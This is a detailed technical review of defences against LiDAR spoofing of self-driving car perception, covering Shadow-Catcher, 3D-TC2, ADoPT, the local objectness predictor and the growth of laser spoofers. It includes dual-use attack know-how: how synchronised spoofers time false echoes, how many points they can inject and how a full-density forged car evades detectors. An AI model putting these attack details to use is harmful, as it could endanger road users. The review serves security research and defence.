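score = (mean of w(s)·w(c) − w₀²) / (1 − w₀²), with w₀ = 0.5^(1/α)

A point on the centre line directly behind the object scores 1, and one in a far corner scores 0. If α is 0.5, a point halfway back and halfway to the side has two weights of 0.5 and a score of 0.2. Shadow-Catcher treats a shadow as anomalous if its score is above a threshold, also 0.2, that the developers chose from their data.

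The score is an average, so one stray point in the worst position produces the same score as a hundred points there. Shadow-Catcher therefore examines anomalous shadows a second time. It groups the points with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points with enough close neighbours into clusters and leaves the rest as outliers. A classifier then uses the number and size of the clusters. This should distinguish a forged object from a real one whose shadow an attacker has corrupted with false points. Of 2,202 real shadows, 86.2% contained no cluster, compared with 4.4% of 543 shadows behind forged objects.

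The developers tested the system on 600 KITTI scenes with a forged car, cyclist or pedestrian made of at most 200 points and placed 5 to 8 metres away. Using the score, the system identified 94% of the forged objects and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the real ones, for an overall accuracy of 94%. The often-quoted figure of 96% is for the second step, which classifies shadows as those of forged or real objects.

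Results were similar for cars, pedestrians and cyclists, which is the main advance over CARLO. However, the boxes came from KITTI's labels and the known positions of the forgeries. A real detector's less accurate boxes, which caused most of CARLO's remaining errors, would also shift the shadow region. Shadow-Catcher reports being more than twice as fast as earlier work, but the comparison is with the 100 milliseconds of CARLO's slow test. CARLO as a whole averages 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle, while Shadow-Catcher averages 3 to 21 milliseconds per object.

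The method has a limited range because spoofing creates a kind of shadow. When the LiDAR records only the strongest return from each pulse, every false point removes the real return behind it. In KITTI, a patch of empty road 2 metres square returns 859 points at 5 to 10 metres, so 200 missing returns hardly show. At 15 to 20 metres it returns only 196, so an attacker with 200 points could clear it completely. The developers give 10 metres as a conservative limit, which is far enough to cover forgeries meant to cause emergency braking.

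Within that range, most of the forgeries Shadow-Catcher missed stood where the ground already returned no points. Most of the real objects it flagged had a larger object behind them, whose points fell into the expected shadow.

### Comparing boxes with predicted motion

All the tests so far use a single scan, but a real car 7 metres ahead was usually nearby a tenth of a second earlier. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) turns this into a test called 3D-TC2. A network named MotionNet uses the previous 20 scans to predict an overhead map of the present moment, in which each cell has a label such as vehicle, pedestrian, bike or background. 3D-TC2 finds the most common map label inside each of the detector's boxes and reports a possible attack if that label differs from the detector's. A car that suddenly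 appears would cover cells labelled as background.

You et al. tested 3D-TC2 on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings made with a 32-beam LiDAR. They inserted a forged object about 8 metres ahead in 362 scans, one scan at a time. 3D-TC2 caught 98.6% of the forged cars that fooled PointPillars and 98.3% of those that fooled SECOND, another detector. For forged pedestrians, the rates were 56.9% and 47.5%. The test takes about 24 milliseconds per scan, most of it spent running the two networks.

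The majority rule explains much of the gap between cars and pedestrians. In nearby boxes that PointPillars reported as vehicles, 84.5% of the cells had the vehicle label. For pedestrians, the share was 55.8%, barely a majority, because the boxes are much larger than the people inside them. For cyclists, it was 1.2%. 3D-TC2 caught 95% of the forged cyclists that fooled PointPillars, but this is weak evidence that it can tell forged cyclists from real ones, because its prediction rarely finds real cyclists either.

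### Tracking points instead of boxes

ADoPT, by Cho and colleagues, estimates how every point moved between two scans (the scene flow) and looks for clusters in the new scan that nothing in the earlier scans can explain. It uses neither the detector nor its boxes.

A small neural network represents the motion. ADoPT does not train it in advance but fits it afresh to each pair of scans, over 30 steps, by minimising

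L = L_chamfer + 2 L_coherence

The Chamfer term moves the points of the older scan as close as possible to those of the newer one. It is the symmetric version of the distance, so it also penalises points in the newer scan that have no counterpart. By itself this term causes trouble during an attack, because the false points pull real points towards them. The second term prevents this by making neighbouring points move together:

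L_coherence = (1/N²) Σ M(pᵢ, pⱼ) ‖v(pᵢ) − v(pⱼ)‖²

Here v(p) is the estimated displacement of point p, and N is the number of points in clusters. M is 1 if DBSCAN puts the two points in the same cluster and 0 otherwise. A cluster adds almost nothing to the sum if it moves as a rigid body, but a lot if it stretches towards a forged car.

ADoPT uses the estimated motion to carry the points of ten earlier scans forward to the present and merges them with the new scan. It then clusters the merged cloud and deletes every cluster that contains any point from an earlier scan, which leaves only clusters made up entirely of new points. Cho and colleagues computed a score from these clusters, which averaged 4.3 for untouched scans and 35.3 for attacked ones, and set the threshold at 15. The plain Chamfer distance between the merged earlier scans and the new scan would not have worked, because it averaged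 0.11 for untouched scans and 0.13 for attacked ones.

The ADoPT paper compares its method with CARLO and 3D-TC2 on nuScenes, using dense forgeries of up to 200 points and sparse ones of up to 64. The rates are calculated per scan, so a false positive is an untouched scan that the method flags as attacked.

| Measure | ADoPT | 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 3D-TC2 with SECOND | CARLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
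| Dense test: false positives | 4.5% | 20.7% | 19.6% | 47.2% |
| Dense test: forged cars caught | 97.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 48.0% |
| Dense test: forged cyclists caught | 98.3% | 95.0% | 45.8% | 49.4% |
| Dense test: forged pedestrians caught | 95.2% | 56.9% | 47.5% | 48.0% |
| Sparse test: false positives | 9.3% | 16.6% | 16.3% | 47.9% |
| Sparse test: forged cars caught | 85.4% | 53.5% | 84.2% | 54.4% |

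CARLO does no better than chance here, far worse than on KITTI. Counting by scan explains some of the false alarms, because a rule that wrongly flags 6% of real objects raises an alarm in almost half of scans that hold ten of them. It does not explain why CARLO misses half the forgeries. Cho and colleagues blame badly fitting boxes. The sensor may also contribute, since a real car returns fewer scan lines on a 32-beam LiDAR than on the 64-beam LiDAR for which Sun and colleagues developed CARLO, and more rays can pass between those lines.

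ADoPT's advantage is clearest for pedestrians, but its reported figures are somewhat flattering because Cho and colleagues chose different clustering settings for the two attacks. A cluster needs at least 17 points with gaps of up to 0.25 in the dense test, and 9 points with gaps of up to 0.75 in the sparse one. On the road, the type of attack isn't known in advance, and a vehicle that ran both versions would get false alarms from both.

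ADoPT is also slow. It takes 2.1 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h covers 29 metres in that time, so the warning would come too late to prevent braking for a spoofed obstacle 7 metres ahead. Sampling the points more coarsely cuts the time to 0.7 seconds and keeps about 87% of the accuracy.

Most of its misses involve forged points that touch a real object, because the two merge into one cluster with a valid history. Cho and colleagues consider this harmless, since the vehicle has to avoid the real object anyway. That is true of a car in the vehicle's own lane, but if the real object is parked at the kerb, the forged part could extend into a free lane.

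### Forgeries that persist

You et al. and Cho et al. tested forgeries that last for a single scan. If an attacker keeps the false car in place for longer, it appears in earlier scans too. MotionNet predicts from 20 scans, which cover about one second in nuScenes, so after that time every scan it uses contains the forgery.

Cho and colleagues suggest deleting the false points as soon as ADoPT finds them, so that they never enter the history. The forged car would then look new in every scan. The same could happen to a real pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. If ADoPT flags the person on first appearance and deletes the points, the person has no history in the next scan either.

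*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) simulated longer attacks using driving recordings from another collection, the Waymo Open Dataset. It copied the points of real cars into new scenes and kept them there for 32 scans, or 3.2 seconds. In one version, the forged car stayed at a fixed place in the world, like a parked car, while the vehicle drove towards it. With 500 to 1,000 points, these forgeries fooled single-scan detectors in 32% to 37% of cases and detectors that combine 4 to 32 scans in 45% to 54%.

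Zhang and colleagues also gave one detector a memory of which parts of the scene should be occupied, and compared each new scan with it before detection. The memory helped against attacks that remove points but raised the success rate of injected cars by about 3 percentage points. They suspect this is because developers routinely paste copied cars into training scenes to provide more examples, which teaches the detector to accept them. The experiment shows that access to earlier scans doesn't by itself protect against injected cars, but it tested memory inside a detector, so it doesn't measure how 3D-TC2 or ADoPT would perform.

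Consistency checks can also protect localisation. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) presents ISD-SLAM, a defence that uses a vehicle's inertial sensors to detect spoofing that shifts its estimated position. It does not test whether a particular car is real. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes cross-checks against cameras or radar as more advanced than filtering or temporal checks, but notes that sensors also disagree without an attack, for example when a camera fails in low light.

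### Surface, surroundings and history

Of these tests, only SOR relies on the spacing of the object's own points. CARLO and Shadow-Catcher need returns from around or behind the object, and 3D-TC2 and ADoPT need earlier scans. The table shows what each source of evidence would contain for five forgeries on the KITTI-like sensor. The entries follow from the geometry, not from a common experiment.

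| Forgery | Spacing of its own points | Space in and behind the box | Earlier scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points spread over a whole car at 7 m | Too wide for this depth | Rays pass through | No trace of the car |
| Points of a partly hidden car at 7 m, moved sideways into an empty lane | Normal | Rays pass beside the visible strip | No trace of the car |
| 200 points spread over a whole car at 24 m | Normal | Close to normal | No trace of the car |
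| 2,000 well-placed points at 7 m | Normal | Close to normal | No trace of the car |
| The same 2,000 points, held in place for several seconds | Normal | Close to normal | Normal after the start |

SOR would miss even the forgery in the top row, because it doesn't compare the spacing between points with the spacing expected at their depth. A better surface test could catch that forgery but not the copied strip.

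Evidence from outside the object can also make a real obstacle look spoofed. A cyclist who emerges from behind a lorry has no motion history, and a pedestrian in front of a parked van may have no clean shadow. The points on either person still have the shape and spacing of a real surface at that depth, which a test of local geometry could recognise without using the rest of the scene.

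## A learned classifier of local parts: the local objectness predictor

The local objectness predictor (LOP) is a neural network that predicts, one pillar of space at a time, whether the points inside belong to a real object. Xiao and colleagues built it to detect the wrong local shapes and low point density of forged cars without a hand-written threshold for either. Like CARLO and Shadow-Catcher, it checks boxes that a detector has already reported. If the LOP classifies too few of the pillars under a box as real, the system deletes the box.

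### Labels from existing boxes

The method divides the whole scene into pillars with a base of 1 metre by 1 metre. Training requires a label for each pillar, but driving datasets such as KITTI label only whole objects, using bounding boxes, so the researchers derive the pillar labels from these boxes. For each pillar, they calculate the intersection over union, viewed from above, with every labelled box in the scan and keep the largest value. The pillar is positive if this value is above 10⁻⁶ and negative otherwise.

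A threshold of 0.5, which is common for comparing two boxes, would make every part of every car negative. A pillar that lies entirely inside a car's box of 4 by 1.8 metres covers 1 of its 7.2 square metres, so their intersection over union is only 0.14. At a threshold of 10⁻⁶, an overlap of about 8 square millimetres is enough, so any pillar the box touches is positive.

The low threshold makes the labels noisy. A car of this size, aligned with the grid at a random position, touches 14 pillars on average, and about half of their combined area lies outside the car. A pillar at the edge may contain only road and still be labeled as part of a car.

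The training has the practical advantage of needing no new annotation, because its labels come from boxes that people have already drawn. Xiao and colleagues call it fully self-supervised and compare it with the way language models learn to predict masked words, which slightly overstates it because the labels still depend on human annotation.

### Seven numbers for each point

To each point's coordinates and intensity, the LOP adds three more numbers. Two give the horizontal offset from the centre of the pillar, and the third is the depth:

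(dx, dy, x, y, z, intensity, depth), with depth = √(x² + y² + z²)

The offsets describe how points are arranged inside the pillar, regardless of where the pillar stands. The depth helps the network relate that arrangement to distance. It adds no new information, since the network could calculate it from x, y and z, but in preliminary trials a version without it was much less effective at separating forged objects from real ones. The researchers give no figures for those trials.

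The network takes exactly 1,024 points per pillar. The method samples at random from pillars with more points and fills the remaining rows with zeros for pillars with fewer. On the KITTI-like sensor, a 1-metre-wide, 1.5-metre-high strip of a car's rear returns about 1,260 points at 7 metres and fewer than 1,024 beyond 8 metres, so the upper limit matters only for the nearest cars. If an attacker spreads 200 points over the whole rear at 7 metres, the same strip contains about 110, which is how many a real car would return from it at about 24 metres. The network's input includes both the point count and the distance, the two quantities it needs to detect this mismatch.

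The LOP also receives the absolute coordinates. The forged cars in the tests stand 5 to 10 metres from the vehicle. If few real cars in the training data stand in the same places, the network could learn to reject pillars there whatever their points look like. The published experiments do not rule this out. Measuring how often the LOP accepts real cars in those positions would test it directly.

### Two networks and one loss function

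Xiao and colleagues built one version of the LOP with PointNet and another with DGCNN, both existing point cloud classifiers. PointNet passes every point through the same small network and then keeps only the largest value of each feature across all the points. Reordering the points doesn't change the result, and neither does duplicating them, so PointNet can't count points directly and can only estimate density from how fully they cover the pillar. DGCNN links each point to its nearest neighbours and calculates features from the differences between them, so it uses the spacing more directly. This may be why the DGCNN version achieved slightly better precision on undisturbed scans.

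Most of any scene is background. An area of 70 by 80 metres contains 5,600 pillars, and ten cars would touch about 140 of them. A network could reach 97.5% accuracy here by calling everything background. The researchers therefore delete negative pillars at random until there are at most 1.5 for each positive one. They also train with focal loss, which reduces the weight of easy examples:

FL = −α (1 − p)^γ log p

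Here p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, with α = 1 and γ = 2. A pillar with p = 0.9 contributes about 0.001 to the loss, and one with p = 0.5 contributes about 0.17, or 164 times as much. Without the factor (1 − p)², the ratio would be less than 7. The factor therefore concentrates training on pillars for which the network's output is still ambiguous.

Training the LOP took about 25 minutes with PointNet and 46 minutes with DGCNN. The researchers estimate that training SVF, the redesigned detector of Sun and colleagues, would take 1.2 to 5 hours, depending on the detector, and would have to be repeated for each one. A trained LOP can be used with several detectors because it needs only their boxes and the original points.

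### Training without forged cars

The training data contain no attacks. The positive pillars come from real objects, and the negative ones from roads, walls, hedges and anything else outside the labelled boxes. The network learns to recognise parts of real objects and is meant to reject forged parts, however they were made. This avoids tying the defence to one attack, which is a risk when engineers retrain a detector on known forgeries.

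The drawback is that the network never learns how to classify a forged part. A pillar from a sparse forgery may contain ordinary road returns with about 100 points hanging above them, which may not resemble either class. The network must still choose one, and the training objective doesn't guarantee that it will choose "background". Only tests against attacks can show whether it does, because the choice depends on what the forgery happens to resemble.

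Some training examples can also make the network more likely to accept spoofed obstacles. A nearby car mostly hidden behind a van is labeled positive even though its pillars contain few points, which teaches the network that a sparse pillar at short range can be real. The network scores each pillar separately, so its output doesn't depend on whether a van is present. If an attacker copies the visible strip of that car to an empty lane at the same depth, the offsets, heights and intensities can stay the same.

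### How the pillars vote

At run time, the LOP gives each pillar a score of 0 or 1. For every box that the detector reports, the system collects the pillars whose intersection over union with the box is above 10⁻³. For a car, this means an overlap of roughly 80 square centimetres, so it leaves out only pillars that the box barely grazes. If n pillars remain and s of them are positive, the system deletes the box when

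s / n ≤ B

The main experiments use boundary values of B = 0.5 and B = 0.6. The system treats a box as fake and deletes it if the share of its pillars that are positive is less than or equal to B. If a car's box covers ten pillars, the system keeps it only when at least six are positive at B = 0.5, or at least seven at B = 0.6.

The vote is much coarser for pedestrians. A box of 0.8 by 0.6 metres, aligned with the grid, touches one, two or four pillars. When it touches two, one negative pillar deletes the box at B = 0.5 but not at B = 0.4. Raising B from 0.5 to 0.6 changes nothing for these boxes, because no possible share lies between those values.

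Precision for pedestrians follows this pattern. With PointRCNN and the DGCNN version of the LOP, it fell from 51.21% at B = 0.4 to 49.59% at B = 0.5 and 49.42% at B = 0.6. Precision falls only if the deleted boxes have a higher share of correct ones than the full set had before the deletion, so more than half of the additional boxes deleted between 0.4 and 0.5 must have been real pedestrians. For cars and cyclists, precision kept rising with B. With the same network, it went from 77.56% at B = 0.2 to 81.52% at B = 0.6 for cars, and from 61.03% to 67.24% for cyclists.

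### Empty pillars

When a car is 7 metres straight ahead, most of its LiDAR returns come from the rear panel. Suppose its box covers a block of pillars two wide and five long. The rear panel fills the two nearest pillars, and the other eight contain a few returns from the roof or none. If all eight counted as negative, the positive share would be 0.2, and the system would delete the car even though the LOP had classified both visible pillars correctly.

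Xiao and colleagues do not fully specify how they treat empty pillars. Because they fill missing points with zeros, an empty pillar would enter the network as 1,024 rows of padding. If those rows are the same everywhere, every empty pillar must get the same score, whether it lies inside a car or in the gap behind a wall. The voting rule divides by n, the number of all pillars under the box, with no exception for empty ones. To increase speed, the researchers suggest scoring only pillars that contain points, as they did in their Apollo tests, but they do not state whether the skipped pillars still count towards n.

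AP on real cars in KITTI did not fall, so empty pillars cannot regularly have counted against a box. Either the network scored them as positive or the implementation left them out. The difference would matter to an attacker. If empty pillars are scored as positive, anyone who can remove the returns behind a fake surface gains extra votes. If they are left out, the decision about a car may depend on two or three pillars.

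A sparse forgery has fewer empty pillars than a real car, because most rays pass between its points and reach the road. Shadow-Catcher's figures imply that a square metre of empty KITTI road returns about 215 points at depths of 5 to 10 metres. The eight pillars behind the fake rear panel would therefore contain ordinary road, and the LOP was trained on thousands of negative examples of road. The vote may catch many forgeries because they leave ground visible that a real car would hide. CARLO uses the same evidence. The experiments do not show how much of the LOP's success comes from this and how much from the shape or spacing of the forged points.

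### Detection accuracy under attack

For the main tests, Xiao and colleagues added forged cars to KITTI's validation scans. The table shows AP on cars under the Physical, Baseline and Roadside attacks. The LOP column covers its four versions, each pairing one of the two networks with one of the two boundary values.

| Detector | Attack | No defence | LOP | Best earlier defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
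| PointPillars | Physical | 70.06% | 70.39–71.11% | 77.05% (Shadow-Catcher) |
| PointPillars | Baseline | 68.57% | 68.61–69.72% | 75.95% (Shadow-Catcher) |
| PointRCNN | Physical | 67.92% | 73.07–73.77% | 72.63% (SOR) |
| PointRCNN | Baseline | 65.95% | 71.87–73.42% | 66.04% (CARLO) |
| PointRCNN | Roadside | 61.59% | 70.82–72.84% | 62.48% (SRS) |
| PV-RCNN | Physical | 70.11% | 71.47–71.87% | 71.43% (SOR) |
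| PV-RCNN | Baseline | 66.39% | 68.30–69.88% | 66.27% (SRS) |

The LOP helps PointRCNN most. Under the Roadside attack it raises AP by 9 to 11 points, while every earlier defence in the comparison adds less than one point. With the LOP, PointRCNN's precision on cars stays above 72% under every attack, whereas with SRS or CARLO it is always below 63%.

For PointPillars, the table provides little evidence about how well the LOP handles forged cars. The LOP raises AP by 0.39 to 1.29 points when there is no attack and by no more than that during the attacks, so a general improvement in detection could explain the entire gain.

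That improvement appears on undisturbed scans with every detector. AP on cars rose by 0.33 to 1.71 points and precision by 2.78 to 7.22 points, with the largest precision gain on PV-RCNN (from 73.12% to 80.34%). The gain must come from removing false detections, such as bushes reported as vehicles, because deleting boxes cannot help a detector find more cars. The researchers attribute it to the LOP learning the features of real objects and to the size of cars, which supply many pillars for training. They do not report recall separately, and the system may have deleted some real cars even though AP rose. They accept some such errors because they consider forged cars close to the vehicle more harmful.

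### Cases where an earlier defence does better

With PointPillars, Shadow-Catcher has a clearly higher AP than the LOP. At a threshold of 0.6, it reaches 79.47% on undisturbed scans, compared with 73.63% for the best version of the LOP. The gap is almost 6 points, more than four times what the LOP itself adds, though Xiao and colleagues call Shadow-Catcher's AP only "slightly higher". They prefer the LOP because it has higher precision in every test and stops more forged cars. On undisturbed scans, the LOP's precision is at least 81.77%, while Shadow-Catcher's is at most 77.31%.

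The results for Shadow-Catcher are hard to interpret. At a threshold of 0.6, it raised AP by 7 points but lowered precision by 2, which is odd for a filter that only deletes boxes. At 0.2, the value its developers chose, AP fell to 50.58%. Xiao and colleagues describe Shadow-Catcher's score as a measure of the points inside an object's box, but the original method measures points in the shadow behind the object. If their implementation follows their description, they tested a somewhat different method. The AP comparison for PointRCNN and PV-RCNN also omits Shadow-Catcher.

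SOR performs closer to the LOP than the paper's text suggests. On PointPillars, SOR with k = 2 has higher AP under attack than one LOP version, by 0.04 points under Physical and 0.23 under Baseline, although according to the text, the LOP's AP is always higher. These margins are too small to matter in practice. More importantly, SOR sometimes stops a larger share of forged cars than the LOP, by less than 5 percentage points.

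### The claim of 70%

According to the paper's abstract, the LOP eliminates at least 70% of forged cars "in most cases", while the best earlier defence eliminates less than 30%. According to the introduction, this comparison holds when the two defences reduce the detector's normal performance by similar amounts. Without that condition, the comparison would fail in any case where the LOP removes 70% of forged cars and SOR removes slightly more.

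For the seven main combinations of attack and detector, Xiao and colleagues present the attack success rate only in graphs, which plot 1 − ASR against precision. This quantity is different from the share of forged cars that a defence removes. If an attack succeeds in 10% of attempts on an unprotected detector, a defence that does nothing scores 90% on the graph. The share removed is

1 − (ASR with the defence / ASR without it)

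The paper gives both rates for several additional experiments, so this share can be calculated for them. Each range in the table covers the versions of the LOP tested.

| Attack and target | ASR without LOP | ASR with LOP | Forged cars removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, Apollo 6.0.0 | 53.66% | 0% | 100% |
| Physical, EPNet | 44.39% | 0–2.67% | 94–100% |
| Mis-categorisation, PointRCNN | 13.39% | 3.44–5.50% | 59–74% |
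| Mis-categorisation, PV-RCNN | 12.86% | 5.81–6.50% | 49–55% |
| Mis-categorisation, PointPillars | 4.42% | 3.06–3.67% | 17–31% |

The attack succeeded against EPNet even though this detector combines LiDAR with camera images. Checking the LiDAR points separately with the LOP removed nearly all the forged cars from EPNet's output and raised its precision on undisturbed scans from 46.45% to between 59.90% and 71.78%.

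The mis-categorisation attack is meant to make a detector classify a pedestrian as a vehicle. The researchers took the points of KITTI pedestrians with fewer than 200 points each and inserted them into other scans. They then moved some of the points, using an optimisation method called projected gradient descent, to raise the detector's score for "vehicle". The LOP removed at least 70% of the resulting false vehicles only in some versions of the attack on PointRCNN. It removed less than a third on PointPillars, where the attack rarely succeeded even without the LOP. The share also stayed below 70% in most settings when the attacker took the LOP into account.

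The way the LOP labels pillars helps explain why it works at all in this case. It distinguishes real objects from background but not pedestrians from cars, so a copied person could produce one or two positive pillars. The forged box is as large as a car and covers ten or more pillars, so the remaining ones can outvote them. If an attacker causes a detector to report a real pedestrian as a car, the same vote could delete the only box around that person, a risk the experiment did not measure.

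In this experiment, the success rate also understates the damage. PV-RCNN's precision on cars fell from 73.12% to 28.51%, although only 12.86% of the attempts counted as successful. Unless each scan contained many attempts, the injected points must have caused many false boxes that did not count as the intended car. With the LOP, precision recovered to between 61% and 65%. All these attacks aim to forge a car. The paper includes no tests with forged pedestrians, which take far fewer points to imitate.

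### Run time

On KITTI, PointPillars and similar detectors need well under a tenth of a second per scan. In the comparison by Xiao and colleagues, processing a scan took 0.060 seconds without a defence, 0.089 with Shadow-Catcher, 0.114 with SOR, 1.341 with the PointNet version of the LOP and 1.589 with the DGCNN version. KITTI's LiDAR completes ten turns per second, so more than a dozen new scans would arrive while one was processed with either version of the LOP.

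Most of this time was avoidable, because the implementation scored every pillar in the scene. For the Apollo tests, the researchers scored only pillars that contained points and lay under a reported box, and they suggest processing many of them in parallel. With this change, adding the LOP raised the detection stage's average time from 33.36 to 42.48 milliseconds, which reduced Apollo's rate from 30 to 23.5 scans per second. This measurement and the earlier one come from different systems, so they do not give an exact speed-up, but the optimised LOP is fast enough for a sensor that turns ten times a second.

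CARLO's free-space test took even longer in the KITTI comparison, at 2.463 seconds per scan, but in Sun and colleagues' design, CARLO seldom uses that test.

### Driving tests in Apollo

Xiao and colleagues also installed the PointNet version in Apollo 6.0.0 and connected it to LGSVL, a driving simulator. In a closed-loop test, the self-driving system controls the simulated car, so a false detection can change where the car goes and what it scans next. The tests used a single-lane road and a reproduction of Borregas Avenue in California, both with random traffic.

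The LOP reduced the Physical attack's success rate from 53.66% to 0% and raised precision from 8.33% to 100%. Without the LOP, forged cars remained visible even after Apollo had combined its detections into tracks.

The researchers do not state how many attempts these percentages are based on. The smallest sample that fits the first percentage is 41 attempts with 22 successes. If each success produced one false box and Apollo also reported two real objects, precision would be 2 in 24, or 8.33%. Larger samples could produce the same figures. But if these numbers are right, the test shows a strong effect on forged cars, since zero successes in 41 attempts would put the true rate below about 7% with 95% confidence. It would show almost nothing about how often the LOP deletes real objects, because there were only two to delete.

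A second test measured how often forged points caused harsh braking, defined as the planning software stopping the car in less than a second. The researchers chose five forged point sets that had fooled Apollo or another detector in at least one scan and injected them into 15 driving sequences. Harsh braking occurred in 2 of 15 runs without the LOP and in none of 15 with it.

Those numbers are too small to establish a reduction. If the LOP had no effect and two harsh stops occurred at random among 30 runs, both would fall in the unprotected group about 24% of the time. Zero events in 15 runs are also compatible with a true rate as high as 18%, which is above the 13% measured without the defence. The test is better evidence of how the defence works than of how often it works. In the illustrated example, the forged car disappears from Apollo's output and the planned route continues normally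 to the crossroads. The test also shows that a successful forgery often doesn't cause an emergency stop, since 13 of the 15 unprotected runs had none.

Both tests took place in simulation. The paper's introduction mentions recordings from a test vehicle with a 128-beam Velodyne, but the evaluation includes no results for them. The missing results matter because the LOP learns how many points an object returns at each depth from a particular sensor. A version trained on KITTI's 64-beam scans could misclassify a real car in a 32-beam scan as a forgery, so a manufacturer would probably have to retrain the LOP for every sensor.

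### Later work

No independent group appears to have published a replication of these results. Cho and colleagues group the LOP with other defences based on physical principles and say they all use specialised rules, although the LOP is a trained network. They compared ADoPT only with CARLO and 3D-TC2, so their results do not show whether the LOP would work on nuScenes.

The ATLAS benchmark would be a harder test for the LOP. It covers nine detectors, including several much newer than those the LOP has protected, but Zhang and colleagues did not evaluate the LOP with any of them. For most detectors and attack settings, at least 20% of the forged detections had confidence scores above 0.7, so raising the confidence threshold would not remove the need for a separate check. The forged cars in ATLAS also have up to 1,000 points at depths of 15 to 20 metres. A fully visible car rear would return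 about 280 to 490 points at those depths on the KITTI-like sensor, so low density would no longer distinguish these forgeries from real cars.

Learned defences published since 2025 mostly address other problems. *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative model to remove suspicious points before detection. Like the LOP, it works with different detectors and needs no advance description of the attack, but it protects against objects that an attacker places around a real vehicle to hide it, rather than against fake obstacles.

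*Dynamic Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes Hyper3Def, a defence that changes the detector instead of checking its output. Attackers usually need a fixed model to plan an effective change to the point cloud, so Hyper3Def varies the model. In tests on public data and an embedded system, it outperformed adversarial training against adaptive attacks. Varying the model could make optimised forgeries harder to produce, but the Physical attack requires no access to the model.

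Two methods from 2026 use full-waveform LiDAR, which keeps the whole returning light signal over time, whereas an ordinary LiDAR reduces it to a few points. *Ghost-FWL* (2026) classifies peaks in that signal as glass, ghost, object or noise and deletes the points that belong to ghosts. It uses focal loss for the same reason as the LOP, since ghosts are rare compared with noise, but it learns from labelled examples of what it should remove, which the LOP does not. PULSAR-Net, the system in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), reconstructs scans in which an attacker has flooded the sensor with pulses. It trains on attacks simulated from ordinary point clouds, which avoids recording real attacks but ties the training to one model of how jamming works.

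Neither approach replaces the LOP's check of individual obstacles for signs of forgery. Forgeries made from genuine returns remain a separate problem. According to *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026), current spoofing defences cannot distinguish mirror phantoms from real objects, because every point in a phantom is a genuine distance measurement.

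## Whether laser spoofers can reproduce realistic local shape

Xiao and colleagues designed the LOP against an attacker limited to 200 points per scan, the most a laser spoofer could manage in 2020. Newer spoofers can change more than thirty times as many points, and on one widely used sensor they can arrange them in the shape of a car. Most newer sensors prevent this, so the value of a local shape test depends heavily on the LiDAR it protects.

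### From ten points to several thousand

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) traces the growth of laser spoofing and adds measurements of nine sensors. In the oldest attack, from 2015, a device relayed the LiDAR's own pulses back and produced at least 200 false points. These could only appear farther away than the device and in the same direction. Synchronised spoofing removes both limits, because the device predicts when the sensor will fire next and times a false echo to match. The first synchronised spoofer, which Shin and colleagues built in 2017, placed about 10 points. Sun and colleagues reached 200 in 2020.

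*PLA-LiDAR* (Jin, Ji and colleagues, 2023) then reported up to 4,200 points, 20 times more than earlier work. This maximum comes from the paper itself, so it should take precedence over the 2,500 in slides by Xiao and colleagues, though the two figures may describe different conditions. According to slides by Sato and colleagues, the *PLA-LiDAR* team tested two 16-beam sensors, the VLP-16 and the RS-16. The paper's abstract does not specify which one gave 4,200. Several of the same researchers later wrote *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which puts the best laser attack below 3,000 points on a VLP-16 turning at the speed used in *PhantomLiDAR*'s own tests. Speed matters because a sensor that turns twice as fast takes half as many measurements per turn.

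| Work | Spoofed points | Sensor | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues, 2017 | About 10 | VLP-16 | Synchronised laser |
| Sun and colleagues, 2020 | 200 | VLP-16 | Synchronised laser |
| *PLA-LiDAR*, 2023 | Up to 4,200 | VLP-16 or RS-16 | Synchronised laser |
| Sato and colleagues, 2023 | 6,131–7,950 | VLP-16 | Synchronised laser |
| Jin and colleagues, 2024 | Over 16,000 | VLP-16 | Electromagnetic interference |

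Sato and colleagues counted every point that their laser changed in one scan. With the spoofer 2 metres away indoors, 6,523 spoofed points covered 82.7° of azimuth, and the attack changed 98.5% of the measurements in that range. These figures imply 80 measurements per degree, which is what 16 lasers with a horizontal step of 0.2° provide. The spoofed pattern could therefore hardly be denser, so a higher count at the same rotation speed would need a wider attack.

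Much of the improvement came from the optics. The researchers used an adjustable lens to keep the beam parallel, because a spreading beam weakens with distance and a converging one is hard to aim. An earlier spoofer had changed fewer than 1,000 points outdoors at 8 to 10 metres, while theirs changed more than 6,500.

### Drawing a chosen shape

In chosen pattern injection, the attacker uses a laser to place points in a shape chosen in advance. Earlier attack papers mostly assumed that attackers could do this. Sato and colleagues demonstrated it on the VLP-16 by drawing a car, a person and a line of text, and measured how accurately the points landed.

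The spoofer first uses a photodiode to detect a pulse from the LiDAR, which reveals where the sensor is in its scan. A function generator uses the sensor's known firing pattern to calculate when each chosen ray will fire. To create a point at depth r, the spoofer must deliver a false pulse to the sensor 2r/c after the ray fires. If this pulse is stronger than the real echo, the sensor records the false depth.

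The attacker can therefore change a point's depth but not its direction. Sato and colleagues build this into their error model. If p is the intended position relative to the sensor, the injected point lands at

p′ = p + (e₁ + e₂) p/‖p‖

The error e₁ differs for every point and has a standard deviation of about 10 centimetres (0.7 nanoseconds). It comes from imprecise timing within the burst of false pulses. The error e₂ comes from the signal that triggers the burst, so it takes one value for the whole pattern in each scan. Its standard deviation is about 35 centimetres (2.3 nanoseconds).

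An earlier model moved the points forwards and upwards by an average of 1 metre each, although a laser can't move a point off its ray. According to Sato and colleagues, the model overestimated the errors and generally made attacks look less successful.

They then simulated a full-density car in a KITTI scene, with gaps of 0 to 14 metres between the two vehicles. When the sensor had no protection, five detectors trained on KITTI reported the forged car in 80% to 100% of cases. They used a generous criterion for success, counting any overlap between the detected box and the intended car. The simulation also combined scenes from a 64-beam sensor with errors measured on a 16-beam one.

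### Why a full-density copy passes a local test

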